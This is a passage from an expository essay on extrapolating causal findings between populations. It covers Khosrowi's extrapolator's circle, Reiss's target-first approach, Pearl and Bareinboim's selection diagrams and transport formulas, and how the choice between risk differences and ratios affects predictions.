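The official could find out whether g is the same in her town by running an experiment there that varied both the course and the catch-up lessons. But that experiment would measure the effect of the course directly, so she would no longer need the original study. If some pupils in the town already took the course, she could compare those with and without catch-up lessons, but she would have to assume that nothing else explained the difference. She might also look for something easy to measure that correlates with g, such as pupils' attitudes to catch-up lessons. Khosrowi doubts that such indicators are often available. The features that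 matter may show up only in how people respond to the programme, and an indicator that works in one place may not work in another.

Comparative process tracing is a way to check whether the structure is the same. Khosrowi argues that it usually fails for social policies because of a difference between two tasks that are both called extrapolation.

### Effects that nobody has produced yet

In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed liver cancer. Researchers wanted to know whether aflatoxin was one of the causes. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation, because the aim is to attribute an observed effect to its cause. Population studies showed that exposed people had more liver cancer even after researchers allowed for hepatitis B.

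Policymakers usually face what he calls predictive extrapolation. They want to know what a programme will do in a place that has never had it, so neither the cause nor its effect has occurred there. His example is free bed nets treated with insecticide, which protect people from malaria only if they hang them properly:

nets handed out → nets properly hung → fewer malaria infections

In a region that has already received nets, a researcher could check whether households hang their free nets and whether those with hung nets have less malaria. Where nobody has handed out nets, there are none to hang. Malaria records there show how common the disease is without nets, but not whether people would hang them. They might fish with the nets instead, as some people around Lake Tanganyika have done.

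The late stages of the process, which were useful with aflatoxin, do not yet exist. Ordinary survey data cannot make up for this, because they contain no variation in the cause. Steel acknowledges the difficulty, and Khosrowi quotes his remark that "the operation of a program can be examined only where it is implemented". Experience with a similar programme in the same place might help, but only if the old programme worked as the new one would, which is another claim about similarity.

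The objection is strong, but it does not apply when researchers can separate part of the process from the rest and test it. For example, a laboratory can expose human cells to a new chemical before any person has encountered it, so a toxicologist can inspect late stages of the process in advance. Researchers can seldom do this with a household or a school. Khosrowi accepts that it is sometimes possible even for social programmes, and suggests testing the insecticide on mosquitoes from the target region.

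He recommends evidence for the human part of the process that economists have tended to avoid, such as interviews, observation and the judgement of people who know the place. Villagers may be able to say that they would use the nets for fishing. But they may also be wrong about what they would do, or say whatever seems likely to get them free nets, so he advises using several sources and asking people about their neighbours as well as themselves.

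Such evidence avoids the circle because it is too imprecise to replace the trial. No number of interviews would show how many infections the nets will prevent. Khosrowi proposes using interviews to support the assumption that the process is similar, and then using the trial and the usual adjustment to estimate that number.

This is sensible, but his own equation shows a gap in it. Interviews might reveal that catch-up lessons carry a stigma, which would make g negative, but they could hardly show whether a positive g is 4 or only 2. In a town where a quarter of pupils attend the lessons, that difference would lower the average effect from 3 points to 2.5. The error is small here, but it could be large if the moderator were more common or had a stronger effect. Qualitative evidence can therefore rule out the worst mistakes without making the final figure exact.

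### Starting from the target

Reiss suggests avoiding the circularity in another way, by starting with a hypothesis about the target. Researchers usually establish something about a convenient population, then try to justify applying it to the one they care about. He would have them ask instead what they would expect to observe if the hypothesis were true, and what evidence would rule out other explanations.

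He supports this with some arithmetic. Let q be the probability that a study is right about its own population, and r the probability that its conclusion also holds in the target. Let p be the probability that researchers could reach by studying the target directly. Then, he argues, the detour through the study pays only if

r × q > p

If direct study of the target would make the hypothesis 70 per cent probable and r is 0.85, the original study has to be more than 82 per cent reliable to do better. Many experiments are that reliable, but even a very good study cannot make up for a doubtful step to the target. If r is 0.6, a perfect study makes the hypothesis only 60 per cent probable.

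Researchers can combine the two sources of evidence, as Reiss's approach does, although the formula treats them as competing. For example, every known human carcinogen that researchers have adequately tested in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. So if a chemical causes cancer in humans, we should expect a positive result in some animal. Such a result is evidence about humans even if nobody has shown that the animal is a good model.

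The strength of this evidence depends on how often chemicals that are harmless to humans also test positive in animals. If half of them caused cancer in some species, a positive result would double the odds that a chemical was dangerous to humans. If nearly all of them did, a positive result would barely change those odds. Reiss agrees that a positive animal test does not by itself justify concluding that a chemical is dangerous to humans.

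Researchers can also use animal experiments to learn what to look for in people. Vinyl chloride, which manufacturers use to make plastic, caused angiosarcoma of the liver in rats and mice. Doctors later found this cancer in people exposed to the chemical. The cancer is so rare that hardly anything else could explain these cases. The human cases established the danger, so no one had to show that human livers work like those of rats.

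Starting from the target avoids the circle completely in a case like this, but it requires waiting until people have come to harm. Reiss takes most of his examples from cancer research, where the suspected cause is often already present in the population. A ministry considering handing out bed nets for the first time has no cases of its own to examine. It can begin with a hypothesis about its own region, as Reiss recommends, but much of the evidence will still have to come from other places, and the ministry will have to ask whether those places are similar.

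### How much must one know about the target?

In a later paper, *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, Khosrowi (2021) treats the circle as a matter of degree. He says a successful extrapolation must not demand more evidence about the target than researchers can get, and this evidence must not make the original study irrelevant. He adds that how much evidence is needed depends on the conclusion, since it takes less to show that a programme will have some effect than to show how large the effect will be.

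For bed nets to have some effect, it is enough that some households hang them and that the insecticide kills the local mosquitoes. To predict how many infections they will prevent, the ministry also has to know how many households will hang them and how well a hung net protects people in that region. (Selection diagrams, which mark where two populations may differ, help to show exactly which similarities a calculation relies on, but not whether they exist.)

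A small pilot could supply part of this. Khosrowi's worry that handing out even a few nets in the target would lead back into the circle seems too strict. Suppose that in the study 80 per cent of households hung their nets and had half as many infections as before, so infections fell by 40 per cent overall. The ministry gives nets to a few villages in the target and finds after a month that only 30 per cent of households have hung them. It can then expect a fall of about 15 per cent, if a hung net protects people as well there as in the study and the households that hang nets face the same risk of malaria as the others.

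The ministry still needed the trial because the pilot did not measure infections, which would have taken many more villages and much more time. It used the pilot to learn what was easy to observe and likely to vary between places, and relied on the trial for how well a hung net protects people, which is harder to measure and more likely to stay the same. The ministry still has to assume that this protection is equal in both places, but that is a much smaller assumption than that the whole programme will work equally well, and tests on local mosquitoes can partly check it.

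## When does a causal diagram permit the transfer?

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have developed a general theory of how to combine findings from different populations, as the ministry did with its bed-net results from a few villages and those of a trial elsewhere. A researcher draws one causal diagram for both populations and marks every point where they may differ. She then applies fixed rules to find out whether the effect in the target population can be calculated from experiments in the study population and ordinary observations of the target. If it can, the effect is transportable, and the rules also produce a transport formula for calculating it.

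### Observing and intervening

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) relies on the distinction between observing a treatment and imposing it. P(y|x) is the share of people with outcome y among those who happen to have treatment x. P(y|do(x)) is the share who would have that outcome if someone gave x to everyone. Suppose tutoring adds 4 points to a pupil's score, ambitious parents add 10, and all children of ambitious parents get tutoring but no other children do. Tutored pupils then score 14 points more than the others, but tutoring everyone would raise scores by only 4 points compared with tutoring no one.

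The do-operator makes this distinction exact. Behind a causal diagram lies a set of equations, one for each variable, that give its value in terms of its direct causes and some background factors. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data-Fusion in Econometrics*, use an example like this:

schooling = f(family background, other factors)

earnings = g(schooling, family background, other factors)

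To work out what people would earn if everyone had 12 years of schooling, the researcher replaces the equation for schooling with "schooling = 12" and leaves the equation for earnings unchanged. On the diagram, she removes every arrow that points into schooling. Family background still affects earnings, but it no longer affects schooling. The functions f and g can have any form, and she doesn't need to know them.

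Assigning treatment by coin toss does the same thing in the real world. Pearl even says that randomised trials are legitimate because they mimic the do-operator, not the other way around.

### Blocked paths

The theory also needs a way to read off a diagram whether learning one variable could tell us anything about another. A path is any series of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. There are three cases:

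- **A chain**, such as tutoring → practice → exam score. Tutored pupils tend to score higher, but if tutoring works only through practice, then among pupils who practise equally, tutoring makes no further difference. Knowing practice blocks the path.
- **A common cause**, such as tutoring ← ambition → exam score. Knowing ambition blocks the path.
- **A common effect**, such as first coin → report ← second coin. Someone tosses two coins and reports whether at least one landed tails. The coins are independent, so the path starts out blocked. But if we hear that there was at least one tail and then see that the first coin landed heads, we know that the second landed tails. Knowing the common effect, or anything it causes, opens the path.

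If a set of variables blocks every path between two others, it d-separates them, and the two are independent once we know the values in the set. Common effects confuse people most often, because adjusting for a common effect of two variables can create an association between them that was not there before.

### Marking where populations differ

A selection diagram is a causal diagram with extra nodes, labelled S. The researcher draws an arrow from an S node to each variable whose value may come about differently in the two populations, because either its equation or its background factors may differ. Nobody measures S. It works like a switch, with one setting for the study population and another, s*, for the target. An asterisk marks the target's probabilities, so that

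P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x), s*)

An arrow from S to a variable means only that the variable may come about differently in the two populations. Leaving the arrow out is a claim that the variable comes about in the same way in both. Omitting an ordinary arrow is also a stronger assumption than drawing one because, as *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) notes, an arrow stands for a possible mechanism and not a necessary one. The assumptions in a selection diagram therefore lie mostly in the missing arrows. If a researcher has no reason to think that the populations share anything, she has to draw an arrow from S to every variable, and she can then learn nothing about the target from the study.

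### Los Angeles and New York

Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. Age affects both the outcome and who would normally seek the treatment. The only difference between the cities is in their ages, so S points at age alone:

S → age → outcome ← treatment

(There is also an arrow from age to treatment.) Let x be the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. The transport formula is

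P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

The symbol Σ_z means we sum over the age groups. The results for each group come from the Los Angeles trial, and the weights come from New York's population records. We can use the same weights to calculate average effects. If the treatment adds 2 points for young people and 10 for old people, the average effect is 4.4 points in Los Angeles, where 70 per cent are young (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10), and 6.8 points in New York, where 40 per cent are young (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10).

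Demographers have made such adjustments for a century. Pearl and Bareinboim are more interested in why the effect at a given age should be the same in both cities. Their next example shows that the same assumption can fail for another variable. Suppose nobody recorded age, but both cities have results from a language test. Language skill affects neither the treatment nor the outcome, but older people tend to have more of it. In Los Angeles, 30 of every 100 people are old, and all of them pass the test, as do 10 of the 70 young people. The average effect is therefore 8 points among those who pass and 2 points among those who fail.

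In New York, 70 of every 100 people pass. An official who treated language skill like age would predict an average effect of 6.2 points (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2). Whether or not New York is older than Los Angeles, she would be wrong:

| Why more New Yorkers pass | Young and old people per 100 | True average effect | Her prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people there learn languages earlier | 70 and 30 | 4.4 points | 6.2 points |
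| New York has more old people | 35 and 65 | 7.2 points | 6.2 points |

If young New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the official should use the Los Angeles result without adjustment. If New York's population is older, she needs to adjust for age, but she has no age data. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that she can't tell which is true from records of treatment, language skill and outcome. She needs causal knowledge of how the difference between the cities came about, which no statistical method can extract from those records.

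In the last example, z is a mediator. Heart disease takes years to develop, so researchers may use cholesterol as a stand-in when they test a drug. Once they do, companies start to sell other products that lower cholesterol, and the drug may no longer change it as much as in the original trial. Pearl and Bareinboim have in mind one place at two different times, but the problem is the same for two cities. Suppose these shares of people stayed healthy in the Los Angeles trial:

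| | Low cholesterol | High cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 90% | 60% |
| Without the drug | 80% | 50% |

The drug raised the share of people with low cholesterol from 20 to 70 per cent, so 81 per cent stayed healthy with it and 56 per cent without it, an effect of 25 percentage points. In New York, 50 per cent of those who take the drug have low cholesterol, and 20 per cent of those who don't. If S points only at cholesterol, the formula is

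P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z|x)

and 75 per cent of New Yorkers would stay healthy with the drug, an effect of 19 points. The weights must differ between people with and without the drug. If the official used the city's overall cholesterol levels for both groups, as she would with age, she would get an effect of 10 points, because she would have left out everything the drug does by lowering cholesterol.

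This formula requires that nothing influence both whether people take the drug and their cholesterol, although hidden factors can influence both whether they take it and their heart disease. Some New Yorkers must also be taking the drug already, or the official could not observe P*(z|x). A new programme has no such users, as Khosrowi argued about bed nets. If the drug were new to New York, the official would need a small experiment there that measured only cholesterol, like the ministry's pilot in a few villages.

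### Why the adjustment works

Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables S-admissible if, once all arrows into the treatment are deleted, the set and the treatment together block every path from S to the outcome. Their main theorem is that the effect within each group defined by an S-admissible set is the same in both populations.

The proof uses the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Rule 1 allows a researcher to drop an observation that is independent of the outcome, given everything else in the expression, in the diagram without arrows into the treatment. Rule 2 allows her to replace an action with an observation when nothing but the action's own effects connects it to the outcome. Rule 3 allows her to drop an action that has no effect on the outcome. Each rule has an exact condition that she can check by looking for blocked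 paths. The theorem needs only Rule 1:

P*(y|do(x), z) = P(y|do(x), z, s*) = P(y|do(x), z)

The first step replaces the asterisk with the setting of the switch. The second drops s*, which Rule 1 permits because Z is S-admissible. To get the effect in the whole target population, she averages over the groups:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y|do(x), z) P*(z|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

The last step also uses the fact that a treatment can't change anything settled before it began, such as age. When z is a mediator, the treatment can change it, so P*(z|do(x)) has to stay in the formula. In the cholesterol example, Rule 2 lets us replace that term with P*(z|x), because nothing influences both the drug and cholesterol.

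The theorem also explains what went wrong with the language test. If young New Yorkers learn earlier, the path is

S → language skill ← age → outcome

Language skill is a common effect, so the path is blocked unless the official adjusts for it. The empty set is therefore S-admissible. If New York's population is older, S points to age, and only adjusting for age would block the path.

An arrow from S to the treatment never matters, because the do-operator deletes it. New Yorkers might be much more likely to take the drug than people in Los Angeles, but that would not change what the drug does to those who take it.

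### A case where nothing carries over

Suppose S points directly at the outcome, and a hidden factor influences both the treatment people choose and their outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, show that this is the smallest diagram in which no transfer is possible. They construct two models that match on everything a researcher could observe but give different effects in the target.

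Their models are abstract, but a story makes them easier to follow. Half the people in each population carry a gene that nobody can detect. Carriers choose the treatment and other people don't. In the study population, according to both models, a person recovers if they have either the gene or the treatment, but not both. In the target, the first model has people recover if they have both or neither, while the second has everyone recover. The models then predict:

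| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Study, people choose for themselves | Nobody recovers | Nobody recovers |
| Study, everyone gets the treatment | Half recover | Half recover |
| Study, no one gets the treatment | Half recover | Half recover |
| Target, people choose for themselves | Everyone recovers | Everyone recovers |
| Target, everyone gets the treatment | Half recover | Everyone recovers |

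A researcher could not work out the last row even with perfect data for the first four. Neither a larger trial in the study population nor longer observation in the target would help.

If there were no hidden factor, the researcher could calculate the effect by comparing people in the target population who chose the treatment with those who didn't. She would then face the extrapolator's circle again, because she would no longer need the study.

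A researcher whose result isn't transportable can sometimes make it so by measuring another variable. *Causal Inference Across Populations* (Weinberger 2015) describes a company whose drug lowers the risk of heart disease in a trial, but which suspects that other people will respond differently. If its diagram contains only the drug and heart disease, then S, which marks where the populations differ, points at heart disease and the effect isn't transportable. But if people respond differently only because the drug changes their cholesterol by different amounts, the company can add cholesterol to the diagram and point S at that instead. This is a precise version of the idea that knowing how a cause works helps to carry a result elsewhere. Measuring cholesterol isn't enough, because the approach also requires, as Weinberger says, the strong assumption that all the variation comes through cholesterol.

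### What completeness means

The theorem about S-admissible sets is easy to use but misses some transportable effects. Bareinboim and Pearl's algorithm finds all of them. It breaks the effect into pieces and checks whether the researcher can take each piece unchanged from the study or calculate it from observations of the target. If neither is possible for some piece, the diagram contains an s-hedge. This is a group of variables, including the treatment, that are linked by hidden common causes, with an arrow from S pointing into the group. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that an effect is transportable if and only if there is no s-hedge. The arrow from S need not point at the outcome, so an unexplained difference between the populations early in a process can also prevent a transfer.

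The algorithm is complete, which means that when it fails, no other method can produce a formula from the same diagram and the same kinds of data. The researcher then has to find new data or defend a stronger assumption. Pearl concludes that the problem of generalising results is mathematically "solved".

When the algorithm succeeds, the researcher can also see from its formula what to measure. One of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples is a diagram with seven variables and two S nodes. She can ignore two of the variables and needs only two sets of figures from the target. That could save a ministry a good deal of money on surveys, if the diagram is right.

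### Combining several studies

Sometimes no single study is enough, but several are. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, give the example of a drug that affects survival only through a biological marker, which researchers have tested in two places. The first place may differ from the target in how the marker affects survival, and the second in how the drug affects the marker. The effect isn't transportable from either place alone. But the researcher can take the first half of the process from one trial and the second half from the other:

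P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P_a(z|do(x)) P_b(y|do(z))

Here P_a comes from the first place and P_b from the second. With some invented figures, the result can be surprising:

| | Drug raises share with a good marker by | A good marker raises survival by | Effect of drug on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 40 points | 20 points | 8 points |
| Second place | 10 points | 40 points | 4 points |
| Target | 40 points | 40 points | 16 points |

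The effect is the product of the two steps, for example 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A researcher who averaged the two trials, as in an ordinary meta-analysis, would predict 6 points. The true effect in the target is larger than in either trial, because the target combines the more favourable step from each.

The algorithm for several studies is complete too. A later version allows researchers to experiment on different variables in different places, and to run some experiments in the target. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) connects this version to a more general account of when data from more than one population determine a causal effect.

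### When the data leave a range

An effect that isn't transportable may still be partly known. In the gene example, half the people in the target population choose the treatment, and all of them recover. They would still recover if everyone were treated, but the data don't show what would happen to the other half. The recovery rate would therefore be between 50 and 100 per cent, with the two models giving the two ends of that range. This range is precise enough for an official who needs at least 40 per cent to recover.

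*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) generalizes this to finding the lowest and highest values of a quantity in the target that are compatible with the data and the selection diagram. The main use is to find the worst performance to expect in a new setting from a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier that uses only the direct causes of the category has an error of 20 per cent in every setting. Another uses only a consequence of the category and has a small error everywhere, because that consequence arises in the same way in every setting. Similarly, a doctor might diagnose a disease more accurately from a symptom than from the disease's causes, if the disease produces the symptom in the same way in all her patients.

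Ranges also help someone experimenting in the target setting waste fewer attempts. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses between actions in a new setting, trying to minimise its losses while it learns which action is best. If data from other settings show that one action succeeds at most 40 per cent of the time and another at least 50 per cent, the agent never needs to try the first. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) applies selection diagrams to the harder task of learning how to make a series of decisions from records of past decisions that were influenced by hidden factors.

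### The claims in the missing arrows

None of these results helps a researcher decide where to draw the arrows from S. Weinberger observes that the strongest assumption in a selection diagram is that variables without an arrow from S come about in the same way in both populations, and that Pearl and Bareinboim do not try to explain how to justify it. They admit that the assumption requires more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram for one population does.

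A mistake in the diagram can produce a wrong estimate, as in Khosrowi's example of a new course whose effect depends on catch-up lessons. In the town where those lessons carry a stigma, S should point at the exam score as well as at attendance. An official who leaves out the arrow to the exam score will calculate an average effect of 3 points instead of 1, and she won't be able to detect the error from the formula.

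She can test some of her assumptions. If a set of variables is S-admissible, people with the same values of those variables should have the same outcomes in both populations when none of them gets the treatment. In a town that has never had the course, she can compare exam scores with those of the study's control group. If pupils who match on those variables score differently in the two groups, her diagram is wrong. But the town with the stigma would pass this test, because in Khosrowi's equation the catch-up lessons affect only pupils who take the course. She most needs to check the outcomes of treated pupils, which she can't observe in the town.

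The basic theory also assumes that one diagram fits both populations. According to *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026), this requires the same variables, the same arrows, the same meaning for each intervention, and a known list of the variables that may be generated differently in the two populations. Since an arrow means only that an influence is possible, a researcher can often include an arrow that matters in just one population and mark the difference with S. But if poverty causes illness in one country and illness causes poverty in the other, no ordinary selection diagram can represent both, because the arrows would form a loop.

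The 2026 paper extends the theory to models that describe the world at different levels of detail, using a causal abstraction to translate between them. This could help when one survey records who shops, who cooks and who serves the food, while another records only who controls the food. This approach resembles Cartwright and Hardie's vertical search for a more abstract description. Weinberger's objection to that search also applies here, since somebody still has to know that the translation keeps the details that matter.

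Transfer is also harder when people affect one another. A vaccinated child protects her classmates, so the effect of a vaccination programme depends on who meets whom. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) adds social networks to selection diagrams and allows populations to differ only in people's characteristics and in the structure of the network. It therefore assumes that people with the same characteristics and the same contacts respond the same way in both places. That seems reasonable for an infection, but less so for a programme that works through gossip or imitation.

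### Objections and replies

Deaton and Cartwright recommend Pearl and Bareinboim's work, with caveats. They see it as formal proof of their own point that a trial's result helps elsewhere only with many further assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence. But they object that the framework excludes causes that act on each other simultaneously, as supply, demand and price do. This exclusion matters in some cases where scaling up a programme changes its effect. For example, if every cocoa grower used fertiliser, the price of cocoa would fall, which would in turn affect how much growers plant.

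Pearl and Bareinboim defend explicit assumptions on the grounds that others can at least dispute them. They complain that most writing on external validity lists threats, things that might go wrong, and seldom says what would have to be true for a transfer to succeed. Researchers appear prudent when they list threats but invite criticism when they state assumptions, so they "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Pearl adds that if the theory shows an assumption to be necessary, nobody can dismiss it as too strong unless they can offer a replacement.

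This is a good answer to critics of the theory who still apply a trial's result elsewhere, since they are relying on assumptions too, but it is less helpful to an official who doesn't know whether an arrow belongs in the diagram. Needing an assumption is not evidence that it is true, and she may do better to accept a range or run her own trial.

Pearl and Dana Mackenzie write in *The Book of Why* that their methods establish validity in situations that would once have appeared hopeless. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2019), in *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie*, replies that these situations would not have looked hopeless to statisticians, who already had models in which effects vary between groups and methods for reweighting those groups to match a population. He is right about the age example. But the same methods would have given 6.2 points in the language test example, and a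 statistician needs some causal account of the two cities to see why that is wrong. Gelman doesn't deny this, and he agrees that statisticians often think too little about where their assumptions come from.

Gelman also says that in the problems he works on, "everything is connected to everything else". If so, an accurate selection diagram might have arrows from S to nearly every variable, and the algorithm would nearly always report failure. This is a serious practical limitation because the diagrams are qualitative. A tiny difference between two populations, which an official could safely ignore, gets the same arrow as an enormous one.

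The official may therefore do better with an assumption about how much things differ. Pearl and Bareinboim say that their verdicts apply to the worst case, in which any variable may change the effect of any other, and that more transfers become possible if some variables do not interact. Suppose exam scores are lower in the target town for reasons nobody has identified. S then points to the scores in the diagram, and if hidden factors also influence who gets tutoring, there is no transport formula. But the official doesn't need one if she can defend the claim that tutoring adds the same number of points whatever a pupil's starting score.

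## Does it matter whether an effect is stated as a difference or a ratio?

The claim that tutoring adds the same number of points to every pupil's score is clear. But when the outcome either happens or doesn't, as with a stroke, researchers compare two risks, and "the same effect" can mean several things. Suppose 10 per cent of untreated people in a trial fall ill, but only 5 per cent of treated people do. The treatment has lowered the risk by 5 percentage points and also halved it. In the target population, 40 per cent of people fall ill without the treatment. With it, 35 per cent will fall ill if the treatment lowers the risk by 5 points there too, but only 20 per cent will if it halves the risk.

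Researchers also use two other measures. The odds of falling ill are the share of people who fall ill divided by the share who stay well, and the odds ratio compares the odds with and without treatment. The survival ratio compares the shares who stay well (epidemiologists use the name even when nobody's life is at stake). If p₀ is the risk without treatment and p₁ the risk with it, the four measures give these predictions:

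| Measure assumed constant | Value in the trial | Predicted risk with treatment in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference, p₁ − p₀ | −5 points | 35% |
| Risk ratio, p₁ / p₀ | 0.50 | 20% |
| Odds ratio, p₁/(1 − p₁) divided by p₀/(1 − p₀) | 0.47 | 24% |
| Survival ratio, (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) | 1.06 | 37% |

Treating 1,000 people in the target population would prevent 200 cases if the risk ratio stays constant, but only about 33 if the survival ratio does.

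When the untreated risk differs between two populations, at most one of these measures can generally be the same in both, unless the treatment has no effect at all. For the difference and the risk ratio both to match the trial, half of p₀ would have to equal p₀ minus 5 points, which is true only if p₀ is 10 per cent. (There are rare coincidences. A fall from 95 to 90 per cent has the same difference and the same odds ratio as a fall from 10 to 5.)

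Whether a variable counts as a moderator therefore depends on the measure. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, give the example of drugs for high blood pressure, which cut the five-year risk of stroke to 0.6 times its untreated level, both in patients whose untreated risk was 1.5 per cent and in patients whose untreated risk was 20 per cent. The risk fell by 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second. The patients' blood pressure moderates the effect stated as a difference, but not as a ratio.

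The *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide to reviewing medical trials, recommends assuming that the risk ratio stays constant, and doctors usually do. Fuller questioned this assumption, which held for the blood-pressure drugs but may not hold for other treatments.

### Counting the living or the dead

In 1958 the physician and statistician Mindel Sheps proposed choosing the measure based on which people the treatment could affect. A treatment can prevent illness only in people who would otherwise fall ill, and can cause it only in people who would otherwise stay well. According to the paper *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022), researchers in fields from entomology to philosophy have since rediscovered her idea, but few people use it.

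Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2016), in *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, made the idea exact. Let G be the share who still fall ill when treated, among people who would fall ill without treatment. Let H be the share who still stay well when treated, among people who would stay well without it. Then

p₁ = G × p₀ + (1 − H) × (1 − p₀)

If the treatment never harms anyone, H is 1 and G equals the risk ratio, so a treatment that rescues a fixed share of those who would fall ill has a constant risk ratio. If it never helps anyone, G is 1 and H equals the survival ratio, which is constant when the treatment harms a fixed share of those who would stay well. A fixed share is a kind of capacity whose contribution combines with other causes by a rule other than addition.

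In their example of a constant risk ratio, an antibiotic saves only patients whose bacteria carry a certain gene. Suppose half of all patients have such bacteria. The antibiotic then halves the death rate, whether 10 per cent or 40 per cent of patients would have died without it. The ratio stays constant only if the gene is equally common in both populations, has no effect on survival without the antibiotic, and is no more common among frail patients than among strong ones.

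For harm, they imagine a drug that raised the risk of a side effect from 2 to 3 per cent in a trial. In the target population, 10 per cent of people have the same symptom without the drug. If the drug never prevents the symptom, then in the trial it caused the symptom in 1 of every 98 people who would not otherwise have had it. Applying that share to the 90 per cent of the target population who would not otherwise have the symptom gives a risk of 10.9 per cent. A constant risk ratio gives 15 per cent, which would mean that the drug harms 5 of every 90 such people. That share is more than five times the share in the trial, only because the symptom is already more common in the target population.

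Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, use allergic reactions to penicillin to explain why mechanisms that work the other way round are usually implausible. A gene that makes people react to penicillin would keep the survival ratio constant. To keep the risk ratio constant, a gene would have to protect people from severe allergic reactions to any trigger, as long as they avoid penicillin. Our ancestors never took penicillin, so evolution would have spread such a gene to everyone long ago.

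The argument depends on people having long lived without the treatment, so it might fail for fresh fruit as a treatment for scurvy, and it does not apply to a variable such as sex. It also does not support a constant risk ratio for death from all causes, because hardly any treatment could protect someone from every cause of death.

The choice can determine whether a patient gets a treatment. An Israeli study found that Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider a patient whose risk is already 1 per cent, perhaps because of HIV. If the risk ratio is constant, the vaccine raises that risk to 3.2 per cent, or 2,200 extra cases for every 100,000 such patients. If the survival ratio, which compares the chances of avoiding myocarditis, is instead constant at the study's value of 0.999973, there are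 about 3 extra cases. But the lower figure is valid only if whatever raised the patient's risk did not also make the patient more sensitive to the vaccine. Huitfeldt and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for people prone to allergies in general. A doctor who suspects that a patient is more sensitive for this reason shouldn't rely on either figure.

### Russian roulette and vitamin A

Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, connect this reasoning to selection diagrams. They borrow an example from Huitfeldt in which Los Angeles runs a randomised trial of Russian roulette. During the trial, 1 per cent of the control group and 17.5 per cent of the players die. In New York, 5 per cent of people die over the same period without playing. In a simple selection diagram, S marks a difference between the cities and has an arrow directly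 into death, so the diagram gives no transport formula.

Yet anyone who knows how a revolver works can make the prediction. Cinelli and Pearl split the causes of death into poor health, which differs between the cities, and bad luck with the gun, which doesn't. They assume that these causes are independent and that either alone is enough to kill. The game then kills one in six of those who would otherwise have lived, so New York's death rate would be 5 per cent plus a sixth of 95 per cent, or 20.8 per cent. A constant risk ratio would predict 87.5 per cent. The diagram alone could not justify the right answer, because its arrows do not show how causes combine.

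They also test the approach on three real trials of vitamin A supplements for children, two in Indonesia and one in Nepal. Their figures give these death rates:

| Trial | Without vitamin A | With vitamin A | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aceh | 1.06% | 0.78% | −0.3 points | 0.73 |
| West Java | 4.59% | 3.22% | −1.4 points | 0.70 |
| Sarlahi | 1.48% | 1.05% | −0.4 points | 0.71 |

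If vitamin A prevents a fixed share of deaths and causes none, the Aceh trial predicts a death rate of about 3.3 per cent among treated children in West Java, very close to the actual rate. Assuming a constant difference instead gives 4.3 per cent. The close match is partly luck, since Cinelli and Pearl estimate from the two Indonesian trials that vitamin A prevents anywhere from 21 to 48 per cent of deaths. They also warn against applying the result where measles and diarrhoea are not the main causes of death. Vitamin A can't save a child from drowning, so the risk ratio should be closer to 1 where more children die in accidents.

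### Treatments that both help and harm

The risk ratio and the survival ratio can both be badly wrong when applied to a new setting if a treatment helps some people and harms others. Huitfeldt and colleagues describe a treatment that prevents illness in 95 per cent of those who would fall ill and causes it in 1 per cent of those who would stay well. This treatment doubles the risk in a population where 0.5 per cent of people would fall ill without it, but cuts the risk by about three-quarters where 5 per cent would. It acts on each kind of person in the same way in both populations, but a trial in the first would suggest that nobody should take it.

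Cinelli and Pearl show how to calculate the range of possible results when the shares helped and harmed are unknown but the same in both populations. For New York the range is 16.8 to 20.8 per cent. It is much wider in the example of the treatment that cut the risk from 10 to 5 per cent. At one extreme, the treatment prevents illness in half of those who would fall ill without it and harms nobody, so 20 per cent of treated people in the target fall ill. At the other, it prevents illness in all of them but harms one in 18 of the rest, so 3.3 per cent fall ill. All four predictions in the first table are at or above the top of this range.

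A second trial can determine G and H if its participants have a different untreated risk, because each trial gives one equation with the same two unknowns. Suppose Chicago also tests Russian roulette and finds that deaths rise from 10 to 25 per cent. Solving the two equations then shows, without having to assume it, that the game saves nobody and kills one in six. If deaths had risen from 5 to 25 per cent instead, the solution would include a negative probability, so G and H could not be the same in both cities.

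### Which measure needs the least information?

Colnet and colleagues compare how many variables a researcher has to measure in both populations to carry over each measure of effect, without assuming that any of them stays constant. Suppose tutoring adds 4 points to every pupil's score. If untutored pupils average 50 points in the study and 80 in the target, the ratio of tutored to untutored scores falls from 1.08 to 1.05, while the difference stays at 4. To carry over the difference, the researcher needs only the moderators that are distributed differently in the two populations. For the ratio, she generally needs every variable that affects scores and is distributed differently. In one of their simulations, the difference required two variables and the ratio required four.

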